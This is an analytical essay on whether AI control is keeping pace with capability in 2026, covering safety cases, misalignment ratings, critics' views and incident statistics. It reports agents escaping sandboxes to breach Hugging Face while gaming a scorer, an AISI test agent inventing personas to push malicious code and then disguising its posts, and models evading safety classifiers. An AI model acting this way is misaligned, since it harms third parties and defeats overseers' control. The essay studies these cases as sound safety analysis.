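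In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It set out what it thinks a safety case should cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical side, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* the management of training:

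- The developer reviews its training data, penalises attempts to exploit the test environment, and tracks whether the model recognises tests. Too much recognition should block the run.
- Automatic graders do not see the model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- Versions of the model from the training run attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, so that engineers can close the gaps.
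- A live monitoring system alerts a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.
- The developer keeps tamper-proof records, and can trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models.
- Several senior managers review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Those in charge of training answer for safety in their performance reviews.

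A developer could follow the whole list and still not have shown that a particular model is safe. The list describes practices and evidence, but the developer must still argue from them, for each run, that the risk is acceptable. It also covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

OpenAI admits that full safety cases are an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models show complex new behaviour at each level of capability. By November it said it had introduced safety cases as a process. Mowshowitz thinks following the guidelines in full would be a vast improvement on current practice, but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

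### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a published safety case. It supports the company's assessment of misalignment with eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things undetected. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to find. The company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from that kind of misalignment, so its argument depends heavily on its absence.

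Anthropic repeats its overall rating in the system card, or test report, that it publishes with each model. The table uses the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the later cards for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5. The fuller wording for Opus 5 comes from Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
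| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The change therefore came before Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes it to greater uncertainty after the summer's disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to worse test results from one new model. On Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than the older Mythos 5.

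Anthropic does not appear to have changed the scale. The August report lists revisions to Anthropic's policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but none to the misalignment rating. In May, Anthropic (2026) called catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "low", but that rating covered weapons and automated research as well as misalignment, so it does not belong in this series.

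The wording had already been shifting towards higher risk within "very low", but the labels do not show by how much, and they do not measure the gap between capability and control. Anthropic bases its risk reports on both what its models can do and the protections around them, so a change in either could raise a rating. In this case, the rating rose because Anthropic became less sure of its own assessment.

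### Who checks the ratings

Anthropic rates its own products and has a commercial reason to rate them well. Mowshowitz also complains that its models have become too capable for its tests of autonomy, so the company relies on impressions. Anthropic's best defence is that it publishes results that count against it. Its monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks undetected, which bears directly on the first claim in its August report.

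*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports Anthropic's best scores so far on its behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The new model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside its limits, and Anthropic has added tests modelled on real incidents. The company nevertheless left the risk at "low", which suggests that it did not find good scores reassuring enough on their own. Alignment is also only part of safety. Without the safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests as an agent less often than any other model in the comparison.

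METR tested Opus 5.5 before release. It had also tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says METR's findings agreed with the company's low rating for automated AI research. Misalignment is rated separately, so this agreement does not confirm the misalignment rating.

OpenAI is now letting outsiders examine some of the claims that its safety cases would need. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's part, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

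Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

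## The view that the gap is overstated or wrongly framed

The AI companies and their most alarmed employees disagree about safeguards, but they agree that losing control of very powerful AI is a central danger. Other critics reject that premise. Some regard the incidents of 2026 as ordinary security failures. Others think it would be worse for a few companies to own AI, or object that nobody has shown how the predicted catastrophe would happen. They all dispute the idea of a single, growing gap between capability and control.

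### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed alternative. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI may transform society, but that people can and should remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between advancing AI methods, building applications and adopting them. A new model may appear within months, but a bank still has to find a use for it, test it and reorganise work around it. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, and they expect overseeing AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

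The attack on Hugging Face was an awkward case for this view, because the agents did their damage before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which sides with security professionals in treating the attack as mainly a security problem, since OpenAI had not used known precautions that would have prevented it. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, also says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry could have predicted the attack but did not take basic measures against it. He notes that several other organisations had suffered similar incidents in the previous year or so.

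Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" narrowly, for measures outside the model such as sandboxes and monitoring. They think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it, but they do not consider it a solved problem. Their prediction is compatible with a gap today.

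They also say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. They think they were right about one of their main expectations, that dangerous behaviour would become apparent before it could do serious harm. The agents in the summer's incidents were bad at hiding their tracks, though this evidence covers only the agents people caught.

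The admission about precautions is the most important. If control lies largely with institutions, an institution that neglects its precautions has less control, whatever its reasons. Carelessness therefore widens the gap when "control" is defined broadly to include the conduct of companies. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* suggests that it makes little difference to policy whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or its developers are reckless. Either could justify regulation, but the cause affects how strict the rules need to be. Enforcing ordinary security standards would deal with recklessness but might not be enough for a danger that careful developers cannot remove.

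### Concentrated ownership

LeCun, who also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, worries more about who will own AI. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. Ramez Naam also argues, in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that many competing models, including open ones, would reduce it.

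On this view, measures meant to close the gap could do harm. Licensing only a few trusted developers might make models easier to supervise but give those developers great power over everyone else. Naam also thinks defenders need broad access to AI to secure their own systems. The Hugging Face attack supports his point. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the company turned to a Chinese model to analyse the intrusion because the safety guardrails on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models interfered with the work.

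But wide distribution makes control harder, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a copy of an open model running on someone else's computer. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His preference therefore depends partly on a factual question about which he and supporters of tighter control disagree. A person could also accept both dangers and look for a policy that restricts AI models and also limits the power of the companies that make them.

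Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has a more direct commercial stake, because most AI companies use Nvidia's chips and a slowdown could reduce its sales. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes him as one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown and an advocate of light regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and such an agreement would restrict his company too. These interests deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's, but they do not show that either man is wrong. Researchers who don't sell AI chips raise the more serious objections to the evidence.

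### Extinction estimates and routes to harm

Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, told WIRED that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her example, according to Mediafax, is that using today's models in nuclear operations would introduce a very unsafe system that could cause catastrophic failures. An engineer can examine this danger by asking which component the model would influence, how often the model makes mistakes and what a mistake would cause.

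Her complaint fits the public debate better than the research literature. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. However, the review only covers papers up to November 2023, and counting papers does not show whether anyone has examined the particular systems Khlaaf has in mind.

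Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case against putting numbers on existential risk from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in autumn 2026. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support an estimate. Scientists can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid impact partly from physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that stating it as a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

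One possible remedy is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project whose automated forecasters estimate the chance of AI-related losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses because those losses are observable, but extrapolating from them to larger disasters is risky. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−a), where a sets how quickly larger disasters become rarer. If a is 0.5, a disaster with 800 million deaths is about 900 times less likely than one with 1,000. If a is 1, it is 800,000 times less likely. A short record of small disasters might not be enough to tell which value is right, and the largest disasters might happen in a completely different way.

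*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, asks for specific routes to catastrophe. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have long criticised apocalyptic predictions in environmental politics. Among other targets, the paper criticises a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but thought AI might cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The paper asks why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could not make more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong test, because a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

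They also call "misalignment" incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys instructions to solve a problem. People do use the word loosely, but they can resolve the difficulty by saying whether the model defied its user, its developer or both.

### Several problems under one name

The critics' broader charge is that people who speak of "the gap" often treat security failures at AI companies, deliberate misuse and speculation about future systems as one problem, although each has different evidence and different remedies. The critics also object that these people then describe the total as growing, though nobody has measured it.

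| Problem | Main evidence | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| An honest developer's agent exceeds its limits | Incidents and tests | Sandboxes, permissions, monitoring, alignment |
| Someone uses AI to attack others | Crimes, attacks and tests of dangerous skills | Restricted access, repaired software, resilience |
| A future system far beyond human ability escapes control | Theory and extrapolation from current models | Disputed, from better alignment to a halt |

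A rise in one does not establish a rise in the others. For example, if criminals use AI to commit twice as many frauds, developers have not necessarily become worse at confining their own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that neither alignment nor their narrow kind of control protects anyone from a malicious user with his own model. A laboratory could therefore learn to keep its agents inside their sandboxes without reducing the public's exposure to crime.

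Even people who fear losing control of AI sometimes have to illustrate the gap with invented curves. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz reproduces a graph by the computer scientist Boaz Barak in which AI monitoring and aligned AI systems keep misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the curves "fake graphs" but praises Barak's post, and nobody presented them as data. They explain what Barak wants to happen but don't measure how far the world is from it.

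The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a related objection to the idea of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is not a single power that can increase without limit, because every intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word is imprecise, and that later models will be more intelligent still.

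This reply works well for capability but less well for the gap. Saying that one model is more capable than another requires only an ordering, whereas measuring the gap means comparing capability with control, which have no common scale. An observer could still tell that the gap had widened if capability rose while control stayed the same or got worse, but not if both improved.

Researchers have tried to make the problem more precise without producing a single score. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation and its technology as one control structure and looks for the causes of its failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents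 in real use. These methods can identify a weakness or a change for the worse, but neither shows how much control a given increase in capability requires.

### Agents that exceed their instructions without wanting to

Many critics object to describing AI agents as if they had motives. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues apply this objection to the official investigations of the Hugging Face attack. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may overlook the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made, and so help build the company's defence. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame in the same way.

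This argument holds even if the agents had no motives. A company chooses the training rewards, the permissions and the containment for a test, so it remains responsible for the result. But an agent without motives can still do harm. An agent rewarded in training for freeing disk space may, without any malice, delete the only backup of a hospital's records. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that the people most worried about extinction have long said that malice is unnecessary.

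The Breakthrough essay finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to training that rewarded undetected cheating, followed by impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. Christiano also fears that training rewards concealed cheating, but the two accounts differ over whether the behaviour will become harder to prevent as models improve.

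The essay answers that every high-profile incident involved models in training or in deliberately demanding tests, and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in commercial products. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. That is a fair reason not to assume released products behave the same way. But an engineer can learn safely from a prototype's failure only if it happens inside the test area, and these agents reached another company's computers.

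The case for concentrating on outside restraints also weakens as models improve. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that control without alignment is enough. Training can reward whatever works, so an agent may become good at finding holes in a sandbox without having escape as a goal. Narayanan and Kapoor give evidence that known methods would have stopped the July attack, but this doesn't establish how well those methods would work against a much better hacker.

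### Slow adoption and the race to repair software

Slow adoption protects people mainly from harms that come from adopting AI. A hospital that refuses to let AI recommend treatments avoids bad recommendations, but an attacker can still use AI against its computers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, answers a critic who accepts their forecast of slow changes in employment but expects cyber and biological dangers to develop quickly. They disagree with him about restricting what companies may release, but they now accept that cyberattacks have special features that let agents carry them out autonomously. Slow adoption is therefore weak protection against cyberattacks.

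Whether defenders can adapt in time is harder to judge. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* concludes that they have at least a temporary advantage. It cites a defensive project run by Anthropic that found more than 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. It also cites Google's analysts, who found that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year. Saxe also thinks AI has so far favoured defenders.

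But many flaws go unrepaired after they are found. The same editorial cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting the previous year. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to repair critical flaws. Some equipment may wait much longer. Daily Maverick's *The economics of hacking no longer favour security systems* (2026) describes a hospital's building controller that has been online for 15 years with its original password. It survived because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI agents could remove that protection, so past rates of attack may be a poor guide to future ones.

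A critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, showed how little time defenders might have. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, who worked on the repair and says his team independently found the flaw on the night it learned that something was coming. The maintainers had planned to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early. Attackers with similar tools might also need only a hint to find the flaw, while many websites would take weeks to install the repair.

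Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods and struggle more to make money from a break-in than to achieve one. If so, more flaws would not lead to proportionately more crime. But the difficulty of making money does not restrain a state that wants to cause disruption, or an agent that breaks in because it has learned that doing so raises its score. According to Mediafax, Kapoor himself expects that attackers may have an advantage over the next few years while defences adapt.

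Small disasters may speed up that adaptation. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, in 1988. The worm prompted government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks. Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, worries that malicious people will next release swarms of agents with advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked. The comparison is reassuring only if defenders have enough time to prepare between this warning and a larger attack.

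### Acting on a shortfall nobody has measured

People who fear a widening gap can reply that it may be real even though nobody has measured it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers accepts a cautious version of this argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He does not know how worried to be, but he thinks the stakes justify serious study and has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If such work cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit would exceed eight million lives.

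But nobody can validate the 0.1 figure. If the true reduction were a thousandth as large, the expected benefit would be about 8,000 lives. That could still justify funding some mathematicians, but it would be a poor reason to halt an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it imposes a burdensome restriction, such as a ban on releasing open models. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

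Narayanan and Kapoor support acting on a risk without a precise probability if there is a credible account of how the harm would happen and the evidence is strong enough to justify the cost of the response. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes with well-understood causes. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for a pandemic for $1 to $2 per person a year, but governments neglected such advice before Covid and have funded only part of the need since. Narayanan and Kapoor also think security experts should study Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet, which they find somewhat hyperbolic but not obviously impossible.

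That standard works best for dangers that give some warning. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late, and defences against known dangers may not stop an unfamiliar one. Their confidence therefore depends on institutions responding to the smaller failures that come first. They regard the companies' response to the summer's incidents as a test of their framework. Public anger was fierce, but they do not yet know whether it will change how the companies behave.

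## Whether the 2026 incidents show control getting worse

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the attack on Hugging Face mainly on poor security, while Christiano and Amodei fear that training is producing agents that won't stay within their instructions. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both views. Control clearly failed in particular places, but it is harder to establish whether it is getting worse, because that requires knowing how often comparable agents went wrong before.

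### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent proves that it has exploited the flaw by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

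According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a software service they shared. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. It reported no effect on other customers' models or data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

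The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack before the developer, OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the 8 July breakout and six days after the attack ended. That alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network, and staff needed another day to connect it with Hugging Face.

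OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, only 1% to 6% of the agents joined the message board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in to help the group's research into cheating. The average behaviour of isolated agents would have been a poor guide to this danger, which depended on whether the agents could find one another.

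The two investigations differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. On this account, hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up.

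The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say every important removal is marked in the text. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the main evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI.

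### Breaches at other organisations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

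The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes. AISI had asked agents to break into a simulated network and find protected data. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

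The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. But AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped the agents from succeeding. A private security tester reported unsanctioned actions on the internet at about the same time, according to CyberScoop.

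Attention returned to OpenAI in late September. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) lists newly revealed episodes, including a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If this is true, the harm to the public could be greater than at Hugging Face, where the agents were after test material. No court has yet examined the allegation.

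The lawsuit also raises doubts about how much a fast alert helped OpenAI on 20 September. The company's monitors flagged a model in training within minutes of it reaching an outside chatbot. But according to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened.

The evidence for newer cases is thinner. In October the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Cohere sells competing models, and an attempt inside a sandbox is much less serious than a breach. The case still suggests that the problem may not be limited to American companies.

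### Overreaching agents or careless testers

One reading of these cases is that agents trained to score well will go beyond their instructions to do so. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models behind the July attack and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system outside their task. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded these actions because they produced the right answer.

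This reading does not require malice. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

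The other reading puts the blame on the tests and the people running them. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to have no solution. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task's chance of coming up there was therefore

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as high if no model had ever solved it. Agents with a task they could complete had much less reason to look for another way to pass.

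OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In late May agents got onto the internet, and an internal team saw some of this prohibited access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

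The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during ExploitGym. This finding comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and the company benefits if people conclude that its commercial products are safe.

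AISI's case had similar weaknesses. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its task. OpenAI, whose model was also tested, notes that the prompt named several systems as off limits but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI accepts that its design contributed to the result but doesn't think this fully explains it, because some agents exceeded their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

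The two readings are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Testers have always set some impossible tasks by mistake. A weak agent fails such a task, but a stronger one may find a way out of the test. AISI says it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This is the control lag that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The safeguard stayed the same while the models became more capable, so the gap between them widened even if nobody's security practices got worse.

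That is the best evidence in these cases that control fell further behind. It applies to particular test environments up to July, not to AI in general. AISI has since begun restricting internet access and building real-time monitoring of its tests. OpenAI has isolated its research systems more strictly and paused some training. The gap in those places could now be narrowing.

### Rates from controlled tests

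To find out whether agents are becoming harder to control, researchers need to know the rate of misbehavior as well as the number of incidents. AISI's report is more useful for this than most of the company disclosures because it gives the number of runs. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The breakdown by model can be calculated from the published figures.

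| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The 8% average depends on how many runs each model had, and AISI could have halved it by running the well-behaved models more times. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the five other models had only about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing nine without misbehaving. The runs were not fully independent either, since one Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

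These figures are for models that had internet access and ran without the developers' hacking filters, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. AISI also can't say when the agents knew they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought everything was simulated would raise a different problem from one that knowingly deceived a stranger, but the maintainer would have been at equal risk from both.

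AISI had earlier measured cheating in its hacking tests, defining cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). This order was reversed in the July incident, where Anthropic's model was the worse of the two. The difference could reflect the change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the different tasks, or chance. The 7.8% is not directly comparable with the later 21% because the two tests did not count the same thing.

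The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is better in this respect, because AISI tested both models in its simulations. The Next Web reports that with OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra, the newer model, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, nearly five times Sol's rate of 6.3%.

Astra may not have been five times as inclined to attack, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it. Suppose both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. The completion rates would have been 6.3% and 29.1%, almost exactly what AISI found, though the models differed only in skill. Whether the difference was in skill or inclination would matter a great deal to someone trying to align the models, but much less to someone trying to contain them, since a model that fails most of its attacks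 needs less containing.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable outside findings, though the system card included them. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

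Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI may have trained out the behaviour it was testing for without making the model reliable in a setting that AISI designed. Astra may also have recognised one test more readily than the other. Six days after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The available rates don't support a simple claim that the newer model is easier or harder to control, but they do suggest that a developer's perfect score on its own test is not enough to establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

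### What a rising count can hide

Most public discussion relies on incident counts, which can rise even as agents become more reliable. Suppose companies run agents a million times in one year and report 10 incidents, then run them 10 million times the next year and report 40. The count quadruples, but the rate falls from 10 incidents per million runs to 4.

Total harm may still have grown. If each incident causes $1 million in damage, losses rise from $10 million to $40 million. An engineer deciding whether a new safeguard works needs the rate, but people outside the company reasonably care about the total. The gap between capability and control can also widen while the rate falls, because more capable agents may do more damage when they go wrong. If the average incident in the second year cost $5 million, losses would reach $200 million.

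The example also assumes that people find and report the same share of incidents each year. In general,

R = N × p × d

where R is the number of reported incidents, N the number of runs, p the true rate per run, and d the share of incidents that someone finds and discloses. If N rises tenfold and R fourfold, p × d must fall to 0.4 times its earlier value, but the reports do not reveal how much of that fall comes from p. The table shows how different the truth could be.

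| Change in the share found and disclosed | Change in the true rate | Change in true incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | Falls by 90% | None |
| Doubles | Falls by 80% | Doubles |
| Stays the same | Falls by 60% | Quadruples |
| Falls to one fifth | Doubles | Rises twentyfold |

The first and last rows have the same reported figures. In the first, reports quadruple only because people search harder, while in the last, agents have become more dangerous and much better at avoiding notice. Counting the reports more carefully would not distinguish the two cases.

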